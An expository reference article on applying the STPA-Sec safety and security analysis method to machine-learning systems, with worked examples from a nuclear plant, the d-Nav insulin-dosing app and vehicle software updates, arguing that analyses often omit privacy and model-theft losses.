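# Security losses and vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems in STPA-Sec

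## STPA-Sec and its terms: losses, hazards and vulnerabilities

STPA-Sec is a method for analysing the security of a system. The analyst first lists outcomes that are unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as deaths, a failed mission or a leak of private records. The analyst then works out which states of the system could lead to those outcomes, and only towards the end asks who might push the system into such a state, and how. Much security work instead starts with known attackers and software flaws and then considers the damage they could do. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced the method in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as an extension of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique for finding what could cause an accident before one happens.

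STPA and STPA-Sec are both used outside universities. The Air Force made a modified version of STPA-Sec the baseline method for its new Mission Defense Teams, according to *William Young*, a biography page from Sustainability Leaders Network. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that analysts are applying STPA to nuclear power plant systems, and it has looked into how its staff could review the results.

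The terms of these methods come from work on machines that can crash, leak or explode. Systems that contain machine learning can cause that kind of harm too, for instance when a learned model steers a vehicle or sets a drug dose. But several of the best-known attacks on them leave the system working as before. An attacker can copy a model by querying it, or infer from its answers that a particular patient's record was in its training data. Whether STPA-Sec can handle such attacks depends a good deal on what its terms mean and which outcomes an analyst may list as losses.

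### Accidents as a problem of control

Traditional safety analysis treats an accident as a chain of failures. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and the fragments injure people. The remedy is to break the chain at some point, for example with a stronger tank or a barrier against fragments.

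Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this account leaves out a growing share of losses. Software does what its developers intended rather than wearing out or stopping at random, and the intended behaviour can be dangerous in circumstances they did not foresee. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected this effect, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software team had started the program early to even out the load on the processor. Although no component had failed, the program took the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

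Leveson's alternative is a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Under STAMP, a system stays safe as long as controllers keep its behaviour within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between two aircraft. A loss follows when they enforce these constraints inadequately. A controller may be a pilot, a program, a manager or a regulator. It sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback from that process. It acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state the process is in. (In a human controller this is usually called a mental model. It is unrelated to a machine-learning model.) The process model can be wrong even when the controller follows its procedures correctly, as when a gun crew mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one and fires.

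A theory of accidents can be used for security because a broken sensor and an intruder who forges its signal can give a controller the same false information. The controller then issues the same command, and the same damage follows. An analyst who has found the dangerous command and the state it leads to has therefore completed most of the analysis for both the accident and the attack.

STAMP also redefines risk. For Leveson, risk depends on how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, not on the probability of failures multiplied by their severity. This suits security, where nobody has good frequencies for the behaviour of an intelligent adversary. However, it gives analysts no number for comparing two dangers, so they have to rank them by the losses they lead to.

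### The four steps of STPA

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) summarises the four steps of STPA as the losses to prevent, a model of the system, the behaviour to prevent, and how that behaviour could occur. Thomas's tutorial chapter in the *STPA Handbook* explains the steps in more detail.

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. Analysts and stakeholders list the losses and draw the system boundary, which should include the parts that the designers can control. They then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Finally, they restate each hazard as a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must maintain minimum separation". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because people can review a short list and notice what is missing.

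The next step is to model the control structure as a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. A teaching example on the site of IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, has a chemical reactor with two controllers. An operator starts and stops the process, and a computer opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve. The example also includes plant status. The diagram does not show wiring or imply that instructions are obeyed. An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means only that instructions can pass along it.

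The third step is to identify when each control action in the diagram would be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas claim that this list is provably complete. In their example, an airliner's automatic brake controller may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Each entry has to state its context, because a command that was dangerous in all circumstances would never have been included in the design.

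In the last step, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe control action or why a process might not carry out a safe one. Possible causes include missing feedback, a flawed requirement, a worn part and an incorrect process model. STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in this step, where analysts also consider deliberate actions as causes.

Leveson and Thomas recommend going back to revise the initial list of hazards if an analyst finds an unsafe control action that matters but leads to none of the listed hazards. This is only a weak check on the list, because the analyst must first recognise that the action matters.

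It is hard to judge how well the whole procedure works from what its developers have published. In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson refers to hundreds of evaluations, all favourable. One was a controlled experiment on a nuclear plant for EPRI, an electric-power research institute, which compared STPA with four older techniques. Two graduate students spent two weeks on it, and only STPA found an accident that had happened at the plant and that the analysts did not know about. In her 2026 paper she is more cautious, and describes scientific evaluations and comparisons with the traditional tools as beginning. These comparisons mostly concern accidents. By 2014, STPA-Sec had some promising case studies and a planned comparison with professional attack teams. It seems fair to treat the method as a disciplined way of asking questions that has a good reputation among its users,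 but not as a proven security tool.

### Why the list of losses comes before the list of threats

Young and Leveson observe that safety and security people have the same job of preventing losses, "be they operational, financial or mission losses". They want the analysis to shift from the threat, as the immediate cause of a loss, to the wider structure that let the system drift into the vulnerable state that the threat exploited.

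One reason to start from losses rather than threats is that losses are few, and the people who own or depend on the system can usually name them. A defence that starts from threats is only as good as the defender's information about attackers' motives, abilities and targets, which is usually poor. There are also a great many possible attackers, and a defender who prepares for the wrong one may build a useless barrier. Even a defence against the most skilled attackers may not stop less skilled ones, because a simple mistake in a requirement or procedure can let in somebody nobody had considered.

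Another argument for focusing on dangerous states rather than threats is that a system's owners control its design but have very little influence over its enemies. There are probably far fewer dangerous states than threats, so preventing one state can defeat many threats at once, including insiders and unknown attackers. Defenders also do not need to know whether a disruption was deliberate, which even a later investigation may fail to establish.

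Analysts start with a short list and refine it step by step into longer ones, so a reviewer can trace each detailed entry back to a loss and see where a link is missing. The method's proponents concede that nobody can prove such a list complete, but they claim that people make fewer omissions when they work this way.

Analysts using STPA-Sec still have to study threats, but they do so when writing the loss scenarios, which require knowing what attackers can do. A team that did not know that a model's answers can reveal its training data would write poor scenarios, however good its list of losses. Omitting a loss from the opening list is also a considerable risk, because the analysis will then include no hazards, unsafe control actions or scenarios for that loss.

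In *Introduction to STPA-Sec*, Fleming grants that the standard threat-first techniques work well for ordinary information-technology software but finds them insufficient for cyber-physical systems, where software acts on physical machinery. Many machine-learning systems, such as chatbots, are ordinary software in this sense, so the usual reason for switching to STPA-Sec does not automatically apply to them. Using it for them needs another justification, perhaps that their owners often have not decided what they would count as a loss.

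### What counts as a loss

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". Their examples are human death and injury, property damage, pollution, loss of mission, loss of reputation, and "loss or leak of sensitive information", and the definition also includes any other loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. The method is therefore not restricted to physical harm. Their sample list includes loss of life or injury (L-1), loss of mission (L-4) and loss of sensitive information (L-6). Critics dispute whether STPA-Sec gives confidentiality enough weight in practice, but the definition allows for confidentiality losses.

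To find the losses, the analysts identify the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers or operators. Each stakeholder states what they value in the system, such as human life or a supply of electricity, and the analysts restate each value as a loss. The wording must not mention a component or a cause, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not belong on the list. A loss may depend partly on things outside the designers' control. Analysts should also record any loss they decide to exclude.

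An outcome counts as a loss if any stakeholder objects to it, but analysts learn of losses from management, government regulations or customers. A person whose medical record helped to train a model may be neither a manager nor a customer, and may not know that the model exists. Unless a regulation covers such people or an analyst thinks of them, the list could omit the loss that concerns them most.

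### A nuclear plant, traced by number

A nuclear power plant should produce power without releasing radioactivity, and it can fail at either through accident or malice. Leveson and Thomas give sample lists for such a plant, with losses numbered L and hazards numbered H, and each entry includes the numbers of the entries above it. The losses and hazard in the table below come from their lists, and the constraint follows their rule of inverting the hazard. The unsafe control action (UCA) and the two scenarios are illustrations that assume the reactor has a sealed containment building, with isolation valves on the pipes that pass through its wall.

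| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Loss of life or injury to people | |
| L-4 | Loss of mission | |
| L-7 | Environmental loss | |
| L-8 | Loss of power generation | |
| H-8 | Dangerous materials escape from the plant | L-1, L-4, L-7, L-8 |
| Constraint | The plant must not release dangerous materials | prevents H-8 |
| UCA-1 | Operators do not close the isolation valves while radioactive coolant is leaking inside the containment building | H-8 |
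| Scenario A | A pressure sensor breaks and shows a normal value, so the operators think that there is no leak | UCA-1 |
| Scenario B | An intruder replays old, normal readings to the control room, so the operators think that there is no leak | UCA-1 |

An ordinary safety analysis would contain scenario A. STPA-Sec adds scenario B without requiring changes to the rows above it. A remedy such as a second, independent gauge that the operators can read directly would help in both scenarios.

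A release of radioactivity from a plant is a hazard rather than a loss. The plant's engineers can control the release, but whether it kills anyone depends on the wind, which they cannot control, and on how close the nearest town is. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) makes the same distinction, with deaths from radiation sickness as the loss and the plant releasing radioactive materials as the hazard.

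H-8 does not cover the plant's purpose of supplying power. If an intruder triggers a false alarm and the operators shut the reactor down, nothing escapes, but the power stops, and the plant suffers L-8 without H-8 occurring. A full analysis would need another hazard, perhaps "the plant cannot supply power when the grid needs it", which is very close to the loss itself. The *Handbook*'s list has a similar case, in which a surveillance drone "does not complete surveillance mission" (H-7) and the result is loss of mission (L-4). A physical loss usually depends on wind, distance or luck as well as the hazard, but when the loss is a failed service or a leaked secret, the hazard and the loss can be almost the same. This difficulty will matter for machine learning.

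### Two senses of "vulnerability"

In everyday security work, a vulnerability is a specific defect in a product, such as a programming error that lets a stranger run commands on a web server. Public databases list thousands of these defects. The best known is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and a companion catalogue, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), classifies the underlying types of mistake.

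In STPA-Sec, "vulnerability" is the security analyst's name for a hazard. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, give "Hazard/vulnerability" a single definition: a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, for example, the vulnerability is the release of dangerous material. A programming error in the control-room display is only one way the plant could reach that state.

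Repairing a defect closes one route to the dangerous state, but the state remains possible while any other route is open. A product can also have a defect that leads to no loss in the system where it is used. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) criticizes traditional analysis for considering whether an attacker has breached security but not how the breach affects the mission. It proposes that analysts may ignore a vulnerability that has no effect on the mission. This advice is sensible if a vulnerability is a defect, but contradictory in the STPA-Sec sense, because a state that cannot lead to a loss is not a vulnerability.

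From here on, "vulnerability" always means the system state, and a CVE-type defect is a "software flaw". A "threat" is an actor or event that may exploit a vulnerability. Machine-learning researchers also often call a model "vulnerable to" an attack when the attack works on it. That phrase describes an attack route, so it belongs with the loss scenarios.

### A test for placing an item

At the start of an analysis, team members raise concerns in no particular order, such as stolen passwords, angry customers, a failed sensor or a dead patient. The team can use the definitions above to sort them.

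- Would stakeholders object to it even if nothing further followed? If so, it is a loss.
- If not, is it a state of the system that the designers or operators can control, and that could lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings? Then it is a hazard, which is to say a vulnerability.
- If it is instead a way of reaching such a state, it belongs in a loss scenario.

Some items fit none of these. The wind at the nuclear plant can contribute to a loss, but nobody controls it, so it is part of the environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft in flight. This state is controllable and could lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly and a hazard has to be a state that the system should never enter.

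Stuxnet is a good test case because it involved no machine learning and its outcome was physical. This malicious software attacked the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and became publicly known in 2010. Leveson analyses the attack in the method's terms. The loss is damage to the centrifuges, and the constraint is that they must never spin above their maximum speed. The hazardous control action is a command to speed up when they are already at the maximum. One causal scenario is that the controller's process model shows a speed lower than the true one, by accident or by design. Leveson proposes a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, and advises concentrating on preventing the hazardous state rather than on keeping intruders out.

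Most of this passes the test. The damage to the centrifuges is a loss, because the plant's owners would object to it even if nothing followed. A false speed reading belongs in a scenario, because nobody would object to it in itself and it leads to overspeed. However, Leveson words the hazard as the centrifuges "are damaged by spinning too fast", which already includes the loss. By the test, the hazard is only that the centrifuges spin above their maximum speed, a state that operators can control and that may do no harm. Her own constraint has this form, so the slip is one of phrasing, but it shows how easily even an expert can include a loss in a hazard.

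An intruder might instead get into the plant's network, read the speed logs and leave without altering anything. If the owners care only about enriching uranium, the intrusion is at most a first step towards overspeed and belongs in a scenario. If they also regard the plant's operating data as secret, the leak is itself a loss, of the L-6 kind, and the hazard is that outsiders can read the data. The classification depends on the stakeholders' list of losses, but it is less arbitrary than it looks because the analysts have to ask the stakeholders what they count as a loss.

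The test still has a weakness, because people object to few things purely for their own sake. A company minds a damaged reputation mainly because it loses customers and therefore money, yet reputation is among the *Handbook*'s examples of a loss. In practice, the analyst has to stop at the outcome that stakeholders would reject without considering what it leads to. Two reasonable teams could stop at different outcomes.

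### Machine learning and the attacks on it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. The training data for a spam filter, for instance, are old messages, each labelled by a person as spam or not. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. Anyone with access can then send the model a query, here a new message, and get back an output, such as the probability that the message is spam. The model's learned behaviour is what it does as a result of training. No programmer wrote this behaviour down as rules, and nobody can check it by reading the parameters as one would read ordinary code.

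Such a model can be part of a control structure. If the filter quarantines messages, it is a controller, the quarantine order is its control action, and the training data have shaped its decision algorithm. Most of STPA's questions then apply unchanged, such as whether the filter could fail to quarantine a fraudulent message or could quarantine a hospital's test results. Leveson, who gives the subject only one sentence, expects artificial intelligence in process control to worsen the trouble human operators already have supervising automation they do not fully understand.

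A model is also property that other people may want. Its parameters may have been expensive to produce, but they fit in a file. They can retain traces of the training data, and the model's outputs can reveal something about both the parameters and the data. Six attacks come up repeatedly.

- Model theft is obtaining a model, or a working copy of it, without permission by any route, including simply copying the file.
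- Model extraction is model theft by way of queries, in which the attacker trains a copy on the answers.
- Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data.
- Model inversion is using a model's outputs to infer private features of its inputs or of its training data.
- Training-data extraction is making a model reproduce passages or records from its training data.
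- Data poisoning is altering the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

All six are things an attacker does, so the test seems to place them in the loss scenarios, but the analyst still has to classify their results. For example, a competitor may obtain a working copy of the model, or a stranger may learn that a named person's record was in a hospital's data. The analyst has to ask the stakeholders whether they object to the result in itself, and then look for the controllable state that made it possible. That state can be hard to identify because many models exist to answer queries. Answering is therefore more like an aircraft being in flight than a leak of radioactivity, and the hazard has to be narrower than the fact that the model answers.

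## Insulin-dosing software: model attacks as causes of patient harm

In people with diabetes who take insulin, too little leaves blood glucose high, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that can lead to unconsciousness or death. Some patients now get their dose from machine-learning software. An attack on this software can cause the kind of loss that STPA was built to prevent, so it should be one of the easier machine-learning attacks to analyse with STPA-Sec.

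Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) analyzed the security of d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app, in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. They built several tools to help manufacturers find security problems before a device reaches the market. One of these, SAM (STPA-Sec for ML-enabled Medical Devices), uses a large language model to describe how an attack might proceed. They are most concerned about false data injection, in which an attacker feeds wrong readings to a model in use without changing the model itself. They consider it the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect.

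### The d-Nav control structure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised d-Nav in 2019. The app has separate interfaces for patients and physicians. Patients can type in their glucose readings, or a glucose meter can send them through the cloud. The model uses these readings to calculate an insulin dose, which appears on the phone or goes to an insulin pump. The model can run on the phone or on a cloud server, depending on the system's setup.

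In STPA, the model is a controller, the patient's blood glucose is the process it controls, the dose is its control action, and the glucose reading is its feedback. The physician, a controller one level up, sets the treatment plan. A patient who injects by hand is also a controller and can refuse a dose that looks wrong, but an automatic pump delivers the dose without that check.

Mitra and colleagues started from a template diagram for medical devices that use machine learning and adapted it using incomplete public documents about d-Nav. Most manufacturers do not disclose their learning method, so the team guessed that d-Nav uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward).

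### From a false reading to an excess dose

The team chose hypoglycaemia as the hazard and the injection of excess insulin as the control action, or more exactly the unsafe control action, that causes it. Hypoglycaemia fits the definition of a hazard well because it is a state of the process that d-Nav controls, and whether it injures the patient depends on things d-Nav does not control, such as whether the patient is asleep or has sugar within reach.

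SAM describes the attack in nine steps. In outline, an intruder gets into the patient's home network through a known software flaw in the Wi-Fi router and changes the glucose readings on their way to the cloud server. The model then mispredicts the patient's glucose, the dose calculator recommends too much insulin, and the patient or the pump delivers it.

Mitra and colleagues report no test of these steps. Their order also suggests that nobody had tried them, because in step five the attacker alters the readings with a value that is not calculated until step six. SAM ignores safety margins, such as a cap on the dose, and leaves the manufacturer to rule out attacks that existing protections already stop. The account is therefore a hypothesis about d-Nav that the manufacturer could check.

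In *SAMD*, the same group (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later automated more of the work and applied the new tool to five devices, including d-Nav. The tool searched a public database for software flaws in the technologies that each device uses. Of the 165 flaws, a language model picked 57 that might let an attacker insert false data, and the researchers agreed with 36 of these (four of nine for d-Nav). A language model then wrote an attack account for each of the 36, and two other language models judged whether every step was correct. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is an average over the five devices. The figures for each device imply that the judges accepted 32 of the 36 accounts, or 89%. The researchers again report no actual attack, so these percentages measure how plausible the accounts were in the judgment of the two models.

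The d-Nav attack depends little on machine learning. A false reading would also distort the output of a dosing formula written by a person, and such a reading can occur without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues list the case of Dario, another glucose app, which was recalled because some versions could log the same reading twice. The recall covered 126,271 units. An analyst could enter the duplicated reading and the forged reading as two scenarios for the same unsafe control action, as in the nuclear example.

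### What the surrounding evidence can show

The team had earlier examined 15 machine-learning medical devices by hand, from diabetes apps to cancer-detection software, to find out whether other devices were exposed in the same way. For each one, they noted the learning method, published attacks on comparable models, and possible entry points through connected equipment such as cameras, meters and networks. They judged 11 of the 15 vulnerable to false data injection, with consequences ranging from loss of sight to death.

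The count of 11 means that an attack on a similar kind of model exists and that there seems to be a way to deliver it, not that anyone had misled the devices. For eight of the 15, the learning method is again a guess. The share of 11 in 15 is also not a good estimate for the more than 1,016 such devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024, because the team does not say it chose the 15 at random. Five of the 15 manage diabetes, while about three quarters of all authorised devices are for radiology.

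Mitra and colleagues also counted more than 1,460 adverse event reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common named problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. The reports suggest that bad input is a common problem in practice, but not that anyone caused it deliberately. The team says that finding the causes would take an in-depth investigation. The count cannot be converted to a rate because it does not include how often the devices were used.

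These reports are even less useful for identifying losses of information. The FDA's database sorts events into types such as malfunction, injury and death. If a stranger reads a patient's glucose history, the device has not malfunctioned and nobody is injured, so the event would probably never be reported.

Recalls are better evidence that outsiders could interfere with insulin delivery. One recall, in the FDA's highest risk class, involved remote controllers for insulin pumps and affected more than 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change wirelessly. Both recalls concerned possible attacks through weaknesses in the pump or its accessories, not in a learned model.

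The team's last figure comes from the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices, the summary either gives no information about how the manufacturer assessed security or describes a method that the team considers inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment before 2014, but mentions have become more common since.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers put security documents in the marketing submission and leave trade secrets out of the public summary. A manufacturer may therefore have done a thorough assessment that outsiders cannot see, so the 65% figure is better evidence of limited public information than of inadequate security work.

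### Model inversion as a step towards a wrong dose

Model inversion is the part of the d-Nav attack that depends on machine learning. In Mitra and colleagues' text, the attacker uses it to infer sensitive details about a particular patient and then injects the false readings. In SAM's nine steps, inversion comes after the tampering, and the attacker uses it to calculate a false reading that will make the patient hypoglycaemic. The first is model inversion in the usual sense, but the second is closer to searching for an input that produces a chosen output. In either case, inversion matters to the analysis only because it helps cause the excess dose.

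If the intruder infers the patient's details and then stops, the readings still reach the server unaltered, the dose is correct and the patient's glucose stays normal. The intruder now knows private facts about the patient's illness, which most patients would count as a loss in itself. But the analysis does not cover this disclosure, because the only hazard it includes is hypoglycaemia, which has not occurred.

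The search for scenarios would also miss this case. In SAM, the team instructs the language model to show how an attacker could "mislead the ML-enabled component" and how this affects what the device does to the patient. An attack that only reveals information does neither. Hallajiyan and colleagues kept this focus. Their instructions count a loss of confidentiality as a security breach, but an earlier filter discards any software flaw that only discloses information. When one of the language models they tried commented on confidentiality in its account of an attack on d-Nav, they scored the comment as additional information.

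Hallajiyan and colleagues also think that manufacturers, who know the device and the clinical routine, can manage the early steps of STPA-Sec, including choosing the losses. They expect manufacturers to have difficulty with the later steps, which need security expertise. The d-Nav example suggests that choosing the losses is harder than they think. People who think about a clinical routine will naturally think of clinical losses, and in this example even security researchers considered only those.

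Mitra and colleagues give no numbered list of losses and leave readers to infer patient harm from the hazard. A manufacturer adopting the tool could easily mistake patient harm for the only loss. If they had listed the losses and recorded what they excluded, as the *STPA Handbook* recommends, the manufacturer could see that privacy was missing. Their narrow analysis is still reasonable to defend, because a wrong dose can kill and they say openly that they are studying false data injection and hope to cover other attacks on models later. They knew about those attacks, since their background section mentions model stealing and data leakage.

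*GlucOS* (2024), a paper on automated insulin delivery, similarly treats security as protecting the integrity of the dose against attacks and mistakes.

STPA studies of learning systems usually focused on safety, at least up to 2023. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for papers that combined STPA with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems, and narrowed 144 results down to 31. All 31 covered safety, and 23 covered only safety. Five also covered security, two privacy and one reliability. The two privacy papers were about smart televisions and e-health.

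This is probably partly because the search terms included robots and autonomous systems, where physical harm is the obvious worry. Road vehicles were the most common subject. Even so, Qi and colleagues' own example, an emergency braking system, begins with damage to the vehicle, damage to its surroundings and human injury. The d-Nav analysis came two years later and would count as one of the security papers, but its only loss is physical, so adding attackers to an analysis does not by itself add losses.

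### What the FDA includes

The FDA's draft guidance lists seven examples of AI risks that attackers could worsen, and several go beyond wrong diagnoses and doses. One is "model inversion/stealing", in which someone infers details from a model or replicates it. The agency says this threatens intellectual property and privacy as well as the model's performance. Another is data leakage, in which someone gains access to sensitive data used to train the model or given to it in use. The agency's general security objectives also include confidentiality, and manufacturers should describe controls against leakage, such as access restrictions, encryption and the removal of identifying details.

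The FDA's items mostly name attacks or changes in the system, so an analyst could not copy them directly into a loss list. The agency mentions the losses in its explanations of the items, as harm to diagnosis, privacy and intellectual property. An analyst who asked what each risk leads to would list losses including patient harm, disclosure of patient data and copying of the model.

The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026, and a final version would make recommendations, not binding rules. The FDA placed the final version among its lower-priority documents in a list that was online in February 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version has since become one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

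FDA reviewers may already be acting on the draft. According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency has asked many more security questions about AI devices since the draft appeared, including some about access to personal data. The firm presumably advises some makers of these devices, and it gives an impression rather than a count. If it is right, a manufacturer that considered only wrong doses would already have trouble answering those questions.

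### The loss list with two additions

The table below is original to this reference. It lists the hazard and the unsafe control action that Mitra and colleagues chose, the loss they imply, and two additional losses, disclosure of patient data and copying of the model. The new entries describe what could go wrong in a system built like d-Nav. Nothing published shows that d-Nav has these problems.

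| Label | Entry | Leads to | In the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | A patient is injured or dies | | Implied |
| L-2 | Private information about a patient's health reaches people who are not entitled to it | | No |
| L-3 | Someone obtains a working copy of the dosing model without permission | | No |
| H-1 | The patient has hypoglycaemia | L-1 | Yes |
| H-2 | Outsiders can read a patient's glucose readings or doses | L-2 | No |
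| H-3 | Outsiders can obtain answers from the model that reveal private features of a patient | L-2 | No |
| H-4 | Outsiders can read the model's file, or collect enough answers to train a copy | L-3 | No |
| UCA-1 | The system gives more insulin than the patient needs | H-1 | Yes |
| UCA-2 | The cloud server answers a dose request that does not come from the patient's own app | H-3, H-4 | No |
| UCA-3 | The clinic does not withdraw a physician's access when the physician stops treating the patient | H-2 | No |
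| UCA-4 | The server goes on answering an account that sends far more requests than one patient could need | H-3, H-4 | No |
| UCA-5 | The set-up procedure installs the model on a phone where other people can copy the file | H-4 | No |

The original analysis could not have produced UCA-2 to UCA-5, because none of them changes the dose and so none leads to hypoglycaemia. A forged request (UCA-2) could have appeared only as a step in a scenario for UCA-1 in which the attacker then tampered with the readings. In the longer list, an intruder who infers the patient's details causes L-2 even if they then stop.

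The extra losses also change how analysts read the control structure. The diagram of d-Nav shows that the physician has access to the patient's data. For dosing, that access is feedback, and the main concern is that it might be missing or wrong. For L-2, granting or withdrawing access is itself a control action, and someone has to be responsible for it. The choice between phone and cloud was a technical detail in the original, but it matters a good deal for L-3. Running the model on the phone puts its file on a device that the manufacturer does not control, whereas an outsider without access to the file on a server has to resort to model extraction, which needs many queries.

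Here the hazard and the loss can be separated, although the nuclear example suggested that they may be almost the same when the loss consists of leaked information. Unprotected readings crossing a home network put the system in state H-2 even if nobody is listening. L-2 follows only if there is an eavesdropper. The designers cannot control whether there is one, but they can encrypt the readings.

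The separation is less clear for H-3 and H-4, because d-Nav is supposed to answer requests. One answer to a patient's own app is normal, but it is not obvious how many answers an outsider would need to train a copy. An analyst would need evidence about extraction attacks on this kind of model to set a limit for UCA-4.

The table still omits the data used to train d-Nav's model because the control structure covers only d-Nav in use. Qi and colleagues found the same limit in most of the studies they surveyed. If the training data included patients' records, an outsider might use membership inference to learn whose records they were. L-2 is worded broadly enough to include that disclosure, but the analysts could trace it to a control action only after adding the developer and the training data to the diagram.

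The losses can also conflict. To prevent UCA-4, the server might block accounts that send too many requests, but this could deny a dose to a patient whose phone keeps resending a request over a bad connection. The original analysis considered only too much insulin, but a missing dose can also injure a patient, so L-1 would need another hazard for high blood glucose. Differential privacy, which protects individual records by adding random noise during training, can create a similar conflict. The FDA warns that it can make a model less accurate and wants manufacturers to explain how they have dealt with this. In a dosing model, lower accuracy means worse doses, so most stakeholders would presumably put L-1 first and look for protections that don't affect the dose, such as checking who sent each request.

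## Vehicle software updates: adding confidentiality to STPA-Sec

The d-Nav analysis left out the disclosure of patient data, perhaps only because the researchers were studying wrong doses. A car's software update system is a better test of whether the method itself overlooks leaks, and it contains no machine learning to complicate the result. A malicious update can disable the brakes, the kind of danger STPA was made for. But the system also carries the manufacturer's code and sometimes the owner's personal data, which a thief can copy without changing how the car drives.

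### An update system seen through its commands

In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) analysed over-the-air (wireless) software updates for a fleet of self-driving taxis. Their method, called cybersafety, builds on STPA and STPA-Sec. They start with four losses: damage to property, injury or death, degraded availability or performance, and "loss of critical information".

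The rest of the article barely covers confidentiality. Only one of the four hazards, that adversaries compromise the network or infrastructure supporting the vehicles, leads to the information loss. The team found 15 unsafe control actions, and the article lists seven. Five of these concern the updates themselves, such as a control centre installing a fix too late, and none of the five leads to that hazard. The other two do. In them, the operator starts the service without an agreement with its network provider or without safety policies. The article also lists ten detailed requirements, none of which is about keeping an update secret. The full analysis is longer and may cover leaks better.

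Lee and Madnick compared the results of their cybersafety method with those of CHASSIS, a method that uses diagrams of how people might misuse a system. Their table lists 48 requirements for cybersafety and 23 for CHASSIS, although the text elsewhere gives 44 for cybersafety. About half of the extra requirements are managerial and organisational rules. These totals do not show which method is better at finding leaks. Lee and Madnick evidently thought their method could do more to protect information, because they suggest using confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts when looking for causes, and adding a CHASSIS analysis of the information's life cycle.

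### The criticism of control diagrams

In *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu et al. (2021) explicitly criticize STPA-Sec for paying too little attention to matters critical for security but not for safety. Their main example is the confidentiality of data. In a vehicle update system, the control actions are requests and responses between an outside tester and the vehicle's electronic control units (small on-board computers). An analyst who studies these actions will ask whether a unit might accept an illegal request or lose a valid response. But someone may be reading the data even when every request and response is correct, and Yu et al. say that STPA-Sec cannot identify this "directly".

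They give two reasons. The first is that STPA-Sec ignores the security of the channels that carry commands, which is hard to accept because their own summary of STPA-Sec includes the control path among the places where analysts look for causes. The second, stronger reason is that the control diagram leaves out anything that plays no part in controlling the process, so an eavesdropper has no obvious place in it.

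They also complain that STPA-Sec inherits its prompts from safety work and gives analysts little help in finding insecure behaviour or deliberate causes.

### What the data-flow version changes

The same researchers had already applied their remedy to vehicle updates. In *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) studied the in-vehicle part of the system, which installs software and reads out stored information and fault codes.

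The first step stays close to STPA. The team supplies a general list of four losses: life or injury, physical property, non-physical property such as sensitive information, and the environment. Analysts then use three standard security properties as prompts to find hazards. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that the system works when needed. One of the four resulting hazards is that the system leaks sensitive information.

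The next step replaces the control structure with a data-flow diagram. Its basic element is a function, which takes in data, processes them with an algorithm and outputs data. Arrows now represent data passed between functions instead of commands or feedback. For the update system, the functions include checking data at the vehicle's interface, transmitting them over the internal network, and carrying out the requested service in a control unit.

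Analysts then look for insecure function behaviours, which replace unsafe control actions. A function may fail to run, run insecurely, or take too long. It runs insecurely if it uses incorrect input or an improper algorithm, or if it risks leaking information. STPA's four categories of unsafe control action do not explicitly include leaks.

In the last step, the analysts look for causes in the function's algorithm, its inputs, how other parts of the system call it, the computing resources it needs, and the links that carry its data. Each cause refers back to a behaviour, each behaviour to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. The table below lists the entries that concern leaks, using the paper's numbering, where LS stands for loss scenario and IFB for insecure function behaviour.

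| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-3 | Loss of non-physical property, such as sensitive information | |
| H-1 | The system leaks sensitive information | L-3 |
| IFB-11 | A link transmits data with a risk of leakage | H-1 |
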